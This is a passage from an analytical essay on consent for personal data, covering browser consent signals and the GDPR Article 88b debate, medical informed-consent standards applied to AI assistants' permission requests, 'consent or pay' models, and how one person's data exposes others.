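Choosing once in the browser is worth $3.7 a week more than the best consent banner, mainly because it saves time. Banners would be worth as much only if people could answer each one in 0.64 seconds. In the final survey, 62.4% of participants preferred a tool that answers all banners according to their instructions, while 13.4% preferred to answer site by site.

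On average, even imposing the same answer on everyone scores better than the best banner. This comparison is limited because the measure counts time and outcomes but gives no value to a person's permission. Imposed acceptance is also worse than the European norm for people who strongly dislike sharing. The results therefore support asking once, but only weakly support not asking at all.

The model assumes that the browser presents the choice neutrally and that nobody closes the window without choosing. A manipulative browser prompt would affect a user's data on every site she visits. The time saved each week would shrink if websites remembered people's answers, although one choice would still take less time than many.

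A single choice suits cookies because most cookie decisions are fairly similar and a mistake usually does little harm. An agent's actions vary much more. Robb's "always allow" covered both reading a listing and giving out an address, although a mistake with the address could do him a thousand times as much harm. A standing permission works better when it covers actions with similar potential losses, so that the user has only one level of risk to consider.

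### Global Privacy Control and Article 88b

Global Privacy Control already offers a version of the single choice. It is a signal that a browser sends with each page request to tell the website that the user opts out of the sale or sharing of their data. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo support it, and Farronato and colleagues count 12 US state privacy laws that require companies to respect it. A California law signed in October 2025 requires all major browsers to offer an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027, according to *Browser-level consent signals* by iubenda, which sells consent tools.

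The GPC signal fits American law because companies there can often sell data until someone objects, so one general "no" is enough. European law requires consent before a website stores most cookies, whether or not it sells the data. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) finds that European sites that receive the signal can skip consent banners in some situations. But in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, Rijo (2026) reports research suggesting that the signal could not eliminate banners without a clearer law.

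In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88b to the GDPR. It would have required websites to accept a user's consent or refusal as an automatic signal and given large browser makers four years to provide one. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, strongly welcomed the idea because people currently have to repeat their choice on every new website. The technologist Robin Berjon made a similar case in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, which opposes much of the Commission's package but calls this part simplification done well.

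The member states removed Article 88b from their draft on 18 June 2026. On 10 September, 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked them to restore it. The Council left it out of the position it agreed on 21 October, after Germany and France warned that the article could harm the European economy, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

The Council would reduce the number of banners in other ways. KIberblick lists several purposes that would no longer need consent, including anonymous visitor counts and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page's content. Websites would have to let users refuse with one click, then wait four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. Rudl says the wait also applies after an acceptance, but KIberblick and Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait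 for Digital Omnibus talks*, mention only refusals.

The waiting period would help the user who presses the wrong button 5% of the time. With three requests a year, her chance of accidentally accepting within the year is 14%, and with two it is about 10%. To observe the waiting period, a website has to store a record of her refusal on her device. The EDPB and the EDPS suggest a generic marker, identical for everyone who refuses, so that it can't be used to track people. They also want consent to expire after a fixed period. This would add some requests, but it would remind people of choices they may have forgotten.

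Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after considering more than 1,000 amendments. Article 88b could return in Parliament's version or in the negotiations that follow. Under the Council's text, member states would then have another 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law.

### Whether one signal can be specific and informed

Opponents of Article 88b argue that a general signal can't meet the GDPR's conditions for consent. *Europe's Cookie Rules Are Broken*, a lobbying paper on the proposal, objects that a single prompt for all websites and purposes is neither specific nor informed, and concludes that it could not produce valid consent or a meaningful refusal. Lewiatan (2026), a position paper from Polish business groups, argues more narrowly that the signal may work for refusing everywhere, but that valid consent would be hard to obtain through it.

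The narrower objection is more convincing. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, but it doesn't require the same of a refusal. A user can refuse, and so leave the prohibition on tracking in place, without knowing what each company had planned.

Supporters reply that a signal can carry more than one answer. Advanced Data Protection Control, which the Vienna University of Economics developed with groups including noyb, lets people agree to particular purposes and companies, according to Rijo. In a letter, the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) adds that signals would give people one central place to be informed and to consent.

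This answers the objection about specificity but only partly answers the one about information. A user can learn in March what audience measurement is and agree to it for the sites she knows, but she can't yet know who will run a site she first visits in June. The GDPR requires the organisation to tell her who it is before she consents. A signal could therefore replace nearly all refusals, but many acceptances would still need a request when a new company wants the data.

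The lobbying paper also predicts that consent rates could fall from about 70% to 25%, and that European businesses would lose €40–50 billion a year. The 25% comes from research on Apple's tracking prompt, whose wording discourages sharing. In the model by Farronato and colleagues, 82% of users would do best to accept everywhere if they had to choose once. The volunteers in their experiment may mind sharing less than most people, but the gap between 25% and 82% suggests that the result would depend heavily on the prompt's wording. This supports another concern raised in the lobbying paper, that a few browser and operating system makers would control the prompt while competing for advertising themselves.

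An AI assistant can likewise apply a general refusal more broadly than a general permission. If the user with ten years of email tells it never to open messages from her clinic, it can follow that instruction in every later task without asking again. But if she tells it to read whatever it needs, it still has to consider whether she meant to include the clinic's messages.

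## Testing a click against the medical standard for valid consent

Hospitals had to work out what a patient's signature allows a doctor to do long before software companies faced the same question about an AI assistant and a click on "Allow". Under the medical standard, a patient has to understand what she is agreeing to, not just be told about it.

### From Nuremberg to seven elements

The medical standard for valid consent began as a response to research on people who had no choice about taking part. In 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German doctors of experimenting on prisoners, and its judgment included a set of rules for research, the Nuremberg Code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) quotes the Code as saying that the "voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The Code also required that people know and understand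 enough to decide.

The American Belmont Report of the late 1970s followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades while deceiving them about their care. The report based consent on respect for persons and divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

A standard textbook by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gives a longer list, which *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) sets out as seven elements. The patient must be competent and must decide voluntarily. The doctor must disclose the material information and recommend a plan, and the patient must understand both. The patient must then decide in favour of the plan and authorise the doctor to carry it out.

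Material information is what a reasonable patient needs to choose among the alternatives, so a doctor doesn't have to list every known risk. The same limit would shorten most requests for data. Someone who asks an assistant to find the date of a hotel booking needs to know how much of her email it will be able to read, but she doesn't need the whole privacy policy.

### Authorising something and satisfying a rule

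*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally gives a professional permission to act, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. The second is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the institution's rules.

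A person can autonomously authorise something without giving legally effective consent, and the reverse is also possible. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, Carol, who is 19, gives a kidney to her twin sister after long discussions with the transplant team. She has expected to face this choice for years and understands it well, but her consent is legally ineffective because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is 21. A North Carolina statute allowed the reverse by treating a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not.

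Pressing "Allow" is an almost pure example of effective consent because it satisfies the platform's rule that its server must receive the press. The same press may be ineffective under the GDPR's own rules. Neither result shows whether the user authorised anything.

Institutions can easily confuse a person's permission with the procedure for getting it. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden describe, only 26% of American physicians connected informed consent with the patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most thought it meant giving the patient information. Hospital staff also spoke of "consenting the patient" when they meant getting a signature. A product team uses the word in much the same way when it reports its "consent rate".

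Faden and Beauchamp still see a use for rules, because a hospital or a court needs something it can check. They propose judging a set of rules by how well it tracks autonomous authorisation. Other things being equal, one set is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer agreements that are not autonomous.

The invented example of the plain and pushy requests shows why this comparison can be inconclusive. Suppose that a click from anyone who would agree on reflection counts as a real authorisation. The plain request collected 270 of these, missed 30, and let through 70 clicks from people who would not agree. The pushy request collected 295 and missed 5, but let through 600. It does better on two of the three measures, so someone has to decide how many wrongly opened inboxes to accept in exchange for 25 more correct permissions.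 Faden and Beauchamp put the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from autonomous authorisation, here the developer who prefers the pushy request.

### The inbox request, element by element

The user who wanted the date of her hotel stay pressed "Allow" at once, which gave the assistant access to ten years of email. Whether she consented depends on what the assistant then does with that access.

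| Element | Finding the booking | Reading everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Passes, if the account holder pressed the button | The same |
| Voluntariness | Passes, since she could look up the date herself | Doubtful, since she had no narrower option |
| Disclosure | Passes, since she knew the purpose | Fails: the request named the account, but no further use, duration or storage |
| Recommendation | Doubtful, if a narrower search would have been enough | Fails, since the task gave no reason for it |
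| Understanding | Passes | Fails, as far as the assistant can tell |
| Decision | Passes | Fails, since she was deciding about a hotel |
| Authorisation | Passes | Fails, unless she meant to hand over everything |

An AI assistant can't see who clicked, so it can't be sure that person was competent to consent. Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, so a person can be competent to approve a simple procedure but not a complicated one. Most adults can decide whether software may search their email, which makes competence look like the easiest element of valid consent, but the click might have come from a child using her mother's tablet. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) raises this problem for voice assistants and cites earlier work that found high error rates when such devices tried to recognise a particular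 speaker.

Recommendation matters because people rely on experts to tell them what is necessary. The assistant said it needed access to the account. If searching for the hotel's name would have been enough, the assistant resembled a surgeon who recommends a larger operation than the illness requires. Even a patient who understands that operation may agree to it because they wrongly believe all of it is necessary.

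Conversation makes disclosure harder. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) examines a feature of Amazon's Alexa that lets people approve data sharing by voice. In Amazon's sample dialogue, a user asks a ride-hailing app for a car, and Alexa asks whether the app may have her name, location and phone number. The exchange takes about 20 seconds but leaves out who developed the app. By default, Alexa prompts the user again if she hasn't answered within eight seconds. She has already said where she wants to go, and refusing will probably end the conversation, so she has a reason to agree that is unrelated to her data. If she agrees, she can't later withdraw the permission by voice.

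The paper analyzes the design and does not test what users understood. It still applies closely to the inbox, where the request also arrived in the middle of a task. One advantage of asking at that moment is that the user knows what the permission is for. But Seymour and colleagues cite smartphone research in which making requests in context led users to agree more often, especially when the app gave a poor reason or none.

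Authorising something means using one's own authority to permit it, which is more than going along with it. Faden and Beauchamp describe a patient, John, who assents to treatment by submitting to his doctor's orders, without authorising it. Someone who presses "Allow" because the box is in her way is in a similar position.

However, authorisation can be very broad. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously let a physician make all the medical decisions. A user may therefore authorise a great deal without reading any notices, if she knows what is in her inbox and sincerely tells the assistant to use any of it. The hotel user gave no sign of authorising such broad use.

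### A ticked box and 4,500 searchable conversations

In the summer of 2025, people discovered that private ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google searches. The users had used a feature for sharing a chat through a link. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the window they saw when they shared a chat. It had an empty box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a line below saying that this "allows it to be shown in web searches". Google indexed more than 4,500 of these chats, including some with highly personal or sensitive information, according to Fortune (2025).

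OpenAI at first called the label "sufficiently clear", as Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*. It then removed the option. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

The design avoided most of the faults that regulators look for. The box started unticked, users could decline by doing nothing, and the text described what would happen. Many people still seem not to have understood it. Willison points out that to understand the label, a user had to know that a page can be open to anyone with the link and still be hard to find, that search engines keep an index, and that ChatGPT could control whether a page went into it. Some people may have thought they were sharing the chat only with the friend they sent it to.

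Willison adds that hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it on Google, so a user could sensibly conclude that the box means something else. The hotel user may also have interpreted an odd request as a reasonable one, assuming that an assistant looking for one date could not be asking to read her letters from the clinic.

Clearer wording might not have been enough. Meta's AI app had a button for posting a conversation to a public feed, and its text said that anyone could see the post. People published humiliating conversations there too. However, Willison took his screenshot of that text after the first reports of these posts, so Meta may have improved the wording by then.

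The 4,500 chats don't show how often users misunderstood the checkbox, because some users presumably wanted to publish and OpenAI did not say how many people saw the box and left it empty. OpenAI's decision to withdraw the option, after first defending the label, is better evidence that mistakes were common.

European law may be moving towards the medical view of understanding. In a case about the telecoms company Orange Romania, the Court of Justice held that the information people are given must let them easily determine the consequences of consenting. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) interprets the judgment as requiring a company to prove that the customer "actually read and digested" the clause. If that interpretation is right, a log of clicks proves much less than companies have assumed.

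### Take it, leave it or pay

The hotel user would have lost only a minute or two by refusing. Voluntariness is harder to judge when someone who refuses must pay or lose a service she depends on. European regulators have argued about this since November 2023, when Meta told Facebook and Instagram users they could either consent to its full use of their data or pay a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements.

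Three data protection authorities asked the EDPB whether consent on such terms could be free. The board's reply, *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), is not legally binding. The law firm Hunton summarises the answer as generally no for large platforms, with room to judge each case separately. The board's objections included the lack of a genuine choice and discrimination against people with less money, according to CADE's *EU Court dismisses Meta's challenge to EDPB's 'consent or pay' opinion*. Meta challenged the opinion in court and lost.

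Meta is also subject to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. If someone refuses consent, the platform must offer them an equivalent service that uses less of their data. The European Commission found in April 2025 that Meta had broken this rule and fined it €200 million, as Digital Policy Alert reports. Meta appealed, arguing that the decision forces an "unviable business model" on it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

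The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that users would get an effective choice between full and limited personalisation from January 2026. BEUC tested Meta's new screens that month and disagreed that the choice was effective. Users first choose between paying and seeing ads, and only those who choose ads reach the less personalised version, which interrupts their browsing with ad breaks. BEUC thinks the fully personalised version is probably preselected for most people.

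Medical researchers could not make a comparable offer. A patient who declines to join a trial must still get ordinary care, because otherwise she would be under pressure to join in order to get treatment. But social networks don't provide medical care, and charging for a service doesn't normally make customers' choices involuntary.

According to the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, a proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave her worse off than she has a right to be. Patients have a right to ordinary care, so threatening to withhold it coerces them. Under the Digital Markets Act, Europeans have a right to a version of Facebook that uses less of their data, so making them pay to avoid tracking takes away something they are owed. Readers of a small news site may have no such right, and if they don't, the same choice between paying and being tracked might not coerce them.

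This may be why regulators struggle to agree on a single rule. Newman (2025) reports in *EU privacy watchdogs to pursue 'consent or pay' guidelines* that when European authorities met in October 2025, several wanted to ban "consent or pay", while most would allow it under conditions. The British regulator's initial view was that the law does not forbid the model in principle, according to Weil (2024).

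Consent given to avoid a fee is poor evidence of willingness to share, even where it is lawful. noyb puts the consent rate under these systems at 99.9%. In the American cookie experiment, fewer than two thirds of people accepted a neutral banner. The populations differ, and noyb campaigns against these systems, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who consent would refuse if refusing were free.

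An assistant can create a milder version of the same problem by refusing to help unless the user gives it access to her whole inbox. If it could do the task with less access, she has to give up either the help or some privacy for no good reason. She may still have freely agreed to the access the booking required, but she agreed to the rest only to get the assistant's help.

### How well medicine meets its own standard

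Even in medicine, patients' consent often falls short of this standard. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to take part in medical research.

| What participants needed to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could leave at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
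| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| How far their information was confidential | 66.2% |
| What a placebo was | 53.3% |
| Chance would decide which treatment they got | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. The results had not improved in 30 years, despite longer experience and more regulation. Each percentage covers a single item, so the share of people who understood everything will be lower.

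Patients also overestimate what they know. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested understanding with questionnaires. In an Argentine study of 105 patients, 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. Most said they had read the whole form. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* reports that 20% of patients at one cancer centre could not name their diagnosis correctly, although most reported understanding well. A box that reads "I have read and understood" therefore adds very little evidence that the user who clicks it has understood.

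Some of these figures probably understate what patients understood when they consented, because people forget, and researchers often questioned them weeks or months later, or up to five years later in one Canadian study. In an Italian study, patients could consult the form while answering, and those who found the relevant passage did far better. But Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think ordinary patients probably understand less than trial participants, because researchers tend to explain more.

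Medicine has found some ways to improve patients' understanding of what they consent to. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* covers 20 comparisons of electronic consent with paper forms, and in all of them overall understanding was better with the electronic version or not significantly different. For surgery, interactive methods with feedback appear to work best, according to *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*. In teach-back, the doctor asks the patient to explain the plan in her own words and corrects any misunderstandings. In a 2021 survey of hospital residents, only 17% said they routinely used it when sending patients home.

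A conversational assistant could use teach-back by asking, for example, "What do you expect me to look at?" and comparing the answer with the permission. This would cost the developer almost nothing, though it would take some of the user's time. Fewer people would probably agree. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* includes a review in which more information and more time to think tended to go with lower consent rates. Some of the lost agreements would have come from people who did not know what they were accepting, even if the drop looks like a failure to a company that counts agreements.

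### Three accounts that ask for something else

If a third of trial participants don't understand the risks, either much medical research lacks valid consent or valid consent requires less than autonomous authorisation. Several philosophers accept the second conclusion, and each proposes a different standard to replace autonomous authorisation.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argued in 2007 that consent waives particular norms. People have a standing claim that others not cut them, take their blood or read their diaries, and consent sets one of these claims aside for a given purpose. The person needs only enough accurate and intelligible information to know which claim she is waiving. Consenting to an act under one description doesn't mean consenting to everything that follows from it. A patient who agrees to a blood test for anaemia has not agreed to a genetic test, even though the laboratory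 could do both with the same sample.

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Franklin Miller and Wertheimer reject the view that consent to research is valid only when it is an autonomous authorisation. On their account, a researcher may rely on someone's agreement if she has dealt with him fairly and responded reasonably to what he said or signed. His private confusion need not invalidate the agreement if she disclosed what she should have and had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

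Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that researchers must disclose information and try to help people understand it, but that actual understanding is an ideal and not always a requirement. His argument depends on the trial already having an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* takes a similar position on emergency obstetric care, where a full explanation may not be possible.

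Defenders of autonomous authorisation reply that these alternatives still depend on it. *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, a commentary in Bioethics Today, responds to a theory that defines consent by its functions. It points out that these include control and authorisation, so the two approaches differ less than they appear to.

The searchable chats show how the accounts differ. If users did not know that strangers could find their conversations, they did not autonomously authorise that access. For Manson and O'Neill, users had waived their claim against the friend who received the link, but not against everyone with a search engine. On Miller and Wertheimer's account, OpenAI could perhaps rely on the ticked boxes at first, since it had left the box unticked by default and explained it plainly. Continuing to rely on them would have been unfair once OpenAI learned that people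 were publishing things by accident. Sreenivasan's argument would do little to support OpenAI, because nobody independent had checked whether the risk was acceptable.

For personal data, Manson and O'Neill give the most useful account of what a click covers. Most problems with permissions concern scope, which their account addresses directly. In the inbox case, the user waived her claim against a search for the booking but kept her claim that others not read her medical letters. Their account is less helpful where people have no settled norm to waive. Few users, for example, could say what claim they have against software that infers their mood from how fast they type.

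Miller and Wertheimer give better guidance on when an assistant may rely on a click that falls within that scope, because fairness depends largely on things a developer can control and inspect, such as the wording of the request and what the company already knows about misunderstandings. An assistant can't verify that its user understood, but its developer can find out whether, say, a third of users misread the same button. The risk is that companies will judge fairness by their industry's usual practice, even though a request that every competitor makes can still be unfair.

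### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A patient may face a few serious medical decisions in ten years, usually with a professional who has a duty to put her interests first. An internet user may get several requests for data in an afternoon, mostly from companies that profit when she agrees. Reading disclosures as detailed as a surgeon's for every request would exhaust her. If companies adopted the surgeon's consent form but not the surgeon's duties, she would also lack much of what protects a patient.

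In medical research, a review board rejects trials with unreasonable risks before anyone is asked to consent, so a participant who misunderstands the form has usually still agreed to something that other people judged acceptable. The closest equivalent for data is app store approval, which is weak. In a test cited by Seymour and colleagues (2023), the Alexa and Google Assistant stores approved more than 60% of the apps that violated store policies. Sreenivasan's relaxed view of understanding is reasonable when a good review board has already screened the risks, but much less so otherwise.

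Disclosures can also combine to cause harm that a person can't foresee by considering each one separately. If the harms are separate and each disclosure's benefit exceeds its harm, a person who accepts them all ends up better off. But suppose a pharmacy order, a calendar entry and a cancelled gym membership are harmless alone or in pairs, and together reveal a woman's illness. Sharing each gives her a benefit of 1, and revealing the illness causes harm of 50. The first two disclosures are good decisions, but the third leaves her 49 worse off. To tell the third from the first two, she would have to know what the recipient already holds, which no permission screen shows her. By contrast, a surgeon can describe the risks of one operation without listing everything else the patient has ever agreed to.

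In other respects, valid consent is easier to get for data than for surgery. A surgeon can't wake a patient during an operation to ask about something unexpected, so the consent form has to anticipate it. An AI assistant can ask again whenever it needs more data, so it has less excuse for asking for everything at the start. It can often meet a fairly strict standard with a very short request.

### Stricter tests for higher stakes

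In medicine, the scrutiny given to consent varies with the procedure. A nurse takes a patient's temperature once he opens his mouth, while a living kidney donor goes through interviews and tests. Faden and Beauchamp describe a sliding scale for competence that a US presidential commission on medical ethics proposed in the early 1980s. The more a decision could harm or benefit the patient, the more ability she should have to show before others accept it as hers.

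Critics object that a person either understands a choice or doesn't, whatever the stakes. The scale is easier to defend as a rule about evidence, because how sure a doctor should be that a patient understands can depend on the stakes even if understanding itself doesn't. Read this way, the scale can extend from competence to the other elements of consent. It also complements the rule about when an assistant should ask by setting how good the answer has to be.

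The scale can also set different standards for agreeing and refusing. The psychiatrist Willard Gaylin argued that if a treatment has low risks and large benefits, doctors should accept a child's agreement more readily than her refusal. For data, by contrast, a careless "Allow" usually deserves more scrutiny than a careless "Don't allow".

Researchers who store blood samples or health records often can't say in advance what they will study. Under broad consent, a person agrees once to a range of future research, and a committee approves each project. Under dynamic consent, researchers tell her about new uses through an online account, where she can change her mind. This gives her more control than broad consent, which depends on the committee, but she has to respond to more requests.

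Robb's "always allow" resembled broad consent without the committee. An assistant's developer could partly make up for that absence by fixing which actions such a permission can never cover. The developer could also borrow from dynamic consent by having the assistant check in with users in the weeks and months after they first agree, as Seymour and colleagues (2022) suggest for voice assistants. A monthly summary of what the assistant opened would take less time than a prompt for each message, and would let the user judge actual uses instead of imagined ones. Stopping future access is simpler than removing data already used to train a model, which a company may not be able to do.

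| Stakes | Request | Reasonable test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Search the inbox once for a hotel confirmation | One press of "Allow", with refusal equally easy |
| Middle | Read new email every day to keep a calendar up to date | Separate choices of folders and duration, a statement of what the assistant keeps, and a monthly summary with a way to stop |
| High | Send letters from a clinic to an insurer | The user selects the letters, sees who will receive them, explains what she expects to happen, and can cancel before they go |

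The low-stakes request is narrow and the user has just asked for the result, so it needs no quiz. Seymour and colleagues (2023) asked a panel of experts from universities, industry and the public sector about verbal consent, and one theme of the experts' recommendations was to keep the number of decisions small. A developer who saves the demanding questions for a few requests is more likely to get attentive answers.

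Assistants are most likely to go wrong with the middle row. A user may approve access to email as a small matter, which it is for one day's messages, but after a year the assistant may have read about a job search, an illness or a divorce. The developer should choose the consent test based on everything the permission will expose while it lasts.

For the high-stakes request, the assistant could ask the user what the insurer will learn from the letters. If she says only her appointment dates, but the letters also contain a diagnosis, her "Allow" was not valid consent. The assistant can tell her so before sending anything.

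## Uses and people that a user's consent does not cover

A user who picks out the letters for her insurer, knows what they contain and can cancel before they go has consented about as well as anyone can through software. But no one else in her data has consented, including her doctor, who is named in the letters, and her brother, who has years of messages in the same inbox. A company that keeps copies may also find uses for them that neither she nor the company had in mind when she agreed.

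### The consent gap

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can agree to the first use of their data in an AI system but cannot meaningfully agree to everything the system may later produce from it. They call this problem the consent gap and divide it into problems of scope, time ("temporality") and autonomy.

Consent does not cover people who don't know that anyone is using their data. Clearview AI collected billions of photos from social media and other websites for a face recognition tool without telling the people in them. Even people who know their data is being used can't foresee all the results. A voice actor may record audiobooks for a speech system that can later imitate her endorsing a politician. Companies also infer things that people never disclosed. The American retailer Target, for example, identified pregnant customers from purchases such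 as vitamins and cotton balls.

Only some of these problems are limits of consent in principle. Clearview could have asked people for consent, or a regulator could have stopped it. The voice actor can permit audiobooks and forbid everything else without imagining every sentence the system might produce, so her problem is mainly enforcement. Pistilli and Trevelin go too far in concluding that informed consent becomes impossible, since patients can give informed consent to surgery without foreseeing every consequence. They are more convincing about general-purpose models, which have no definite purpose for anyone to agree to. Inference is the hardest case because what a shop can learn from a woman's purchases depends on what it knows about other customers.

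The temporality problem is that people can't fully take consent back. Their data goes on influencing a trained model, developers turn that model into new versions, and its outputs spread and may become training data for other models. Legislators could deal with the new versions by making consent expire. A developer that still has its training data can remove one person's influence by retraining without their share, and the main obstacle is the expense. Nobody can recall every output already in circulation, but the same is true of a letter that a newspaper has printed. Consent can also be valid when its effects are irreversible. A kidney donor's consent is valid if she knew beforehand that she couldn't get the kidney back.

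The autonomy trap is the weakest of the three. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people who exercise their autonomy by consenting may end up with less of it, for example when a lender uses their financial history to classify them as a risk. But many ordinary agreements restrict later choices, including every employment contract. The lender might also reject a woman based on other borrowers' histories if she refused to share her own, so her consent isn't really what reduces her autonomy. Rules about which data lenders may use would help her more than a better consent form.

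| Problem | What law or engineering could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Collection without notice, and uses outside the agreed purpose | Inferences that depend on other people's data |
| Temporality | Permission without an end date, and the data's influence on a model, at a price | Copies and outputs already in circulation |
| Autonomy trap | Particular harmful uses, such as some kinds of credit scoring | Uncertainty about which later decisions the data will affect |

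Pistilli and Trevelin cite HealthKit, Apple's system for health data, as an example of consent done well. Its users control what they share, with whom and for what purpose. This suggests that much of the gap in what consent covers comes from broad permissions rather than from AI itself. But these controls can't help people whose data reaches a company through someone else.

### What one person's data reveals about others

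In the simplest case, a user gives an assistant access to messages that someone else wrote. If she connects an email account that contains a quarrel with her brother, the assistant gets his messages as well as hers.

When users upload their contact lists, they also share the phone numbers of people who may not have agreed to it. Suppose a woman refuses to join an app, but 50 people have her number in their phones, and each independently has a 10% chance of uploading their contacts. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The app will almost certainly get her number, even though about nine in ten of those people keep their contacts private.

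A company can also learn about people whom nobody has mentioned, because what a few people volunteer can reveal the same things about everyone who resembles them. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014).

Suppose a shop has 10,000 female customers, and 1,000 of them let it combine their purchases with their health records. Fifty of the 1,000 buy a certain mix of lotion and vitamins, and 40 of those 50 are pregnant, compared with 10 of the other 950. The remaining 9,000 customers refused to share their health records, but the shop still sees what they buy. If they resemble the women who agreed, about 450 of them buy the same mix, and the shop can estimate that each of those women has an 80% chance of being pregnant, compared with 5% for an average customer. If it assumes all 450 are pregnant, it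 will be right about roughly 360 women who never agreed to tell it and wrong about roughly 90.

A smaller minority would be nearly as useful to the shop. If only 200 women had agreed, about 10 would have bought the mix and 8 of those would have been pregnant, which gives a rougher version of the same estimate. The shop needs a large and typical enough sample, not a majority, so one more refusal hardly protects anyone. But it also needs some data about the women who refused, because without their purchases its estimate for them would go back to 5%. The inference also fails if women who share their health records shop differently from women who don't.

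Economists call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits for people who took no part in a decision. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues argue in *Too Much Data* (2022) that these externalities lower the price of personal data and lead people to share more than is good for them as a group. Suppose a company offers each employee of a large firm $3 for her salary record, and each would lose $10 worth of privacy if the company knew her salary exactly. Once all her colleagues have sold, the company can estimate her salary well enough that she loses $8 worth of privacy even if she refuses. Selling would lose her only another $2 worth, so she takes the $3. Everyone else reasons the same way, and each ends up $7 worse off than if nobody had sold.

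She would have refused if no one else had sold, because $3 doesn't make up for a $10 loss. The company can start by paying the first few sellers more than $10, and then pay the rest much less. An assistant that learned her preferences from this sale would also get them wrong, since it would value her privacy at $3 or less.

Sharing personal data can also benefit other people. For example, patients who share their records for research may help people who never took part. The effects on others are therefore no reason to stop all sharing, but a user's consent can't justify them, because the people affected are not the ones who agreed.

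### The Irish regulator and other people's messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On 4 December 2026, it warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that an agent connected to email or direct messages gets access on an unprecedented scale to some of a person's most private data. The people who write to that person probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may process their data.

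Several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. After talks with the Data Protection Commission, they committed not to. The Commission said that such training does not comply with the GDPR and called it a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users. It stated no exception for cases where the user has agreed.

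That omission fits how consent works. The user can give up her own claim to keep a conversation private, but not her brother's. If a company needed consent to train on the quarrel, it would need his too, and it has no relationship with him through which to ask.

The statement deals only with training, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may read his messages to help her. There is a good case that it may. Someone who writes to his sister expects her to read the message and can hardly object if she gets help finding it again. The GDPR exempts what people do with data in their purely personal or household affairs, though not the companies that supply the software. It seems reasonable for her consent to cover uses of his messages that serve her and that he could expect, but not uses that serve the company. On this view, the assistant may summarise the quarrel for her, but her consent alone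 doesn't allow it to tell anyone else about the diagnosis he mentioned in it.

The commitments apply only to Europe, and the companies are unnamed, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. That makes the commitments hard for users to check. For example, nobody outside the talks can tell whether a commitment now ends OpenAI's exception, which can allow training on Gmail text that appears in ChatGPT's response. For health data and other sensitive categories, the regulator has commitments from several companies and is still negotiating.

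### How developers ask for conversations

The regulator also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training. Most developers also use an opt-out for users' own chats. In 2024 the social network X turned on data sharing for its Grok model by default and added an opt-out setting later, according to Kelly and O'Shea. LinkedIn told the Irish regulator in March 2025 that it intended to train on European members' data. LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests AI* (2025) reports that LinkedIn narrowed its plans, improved its notices and offered an opt-out, and that the regulator kept monitoring the company without approving the training.

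Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had generally not trained on consumers' chats. In August 2025 it changed its consumer terms and asked users to decide whether to allow this. Existing users saw a window with a prominent "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller print, a switch, already on, that allowed training. Users who left it on let Anthropic train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions, and keep that data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers.

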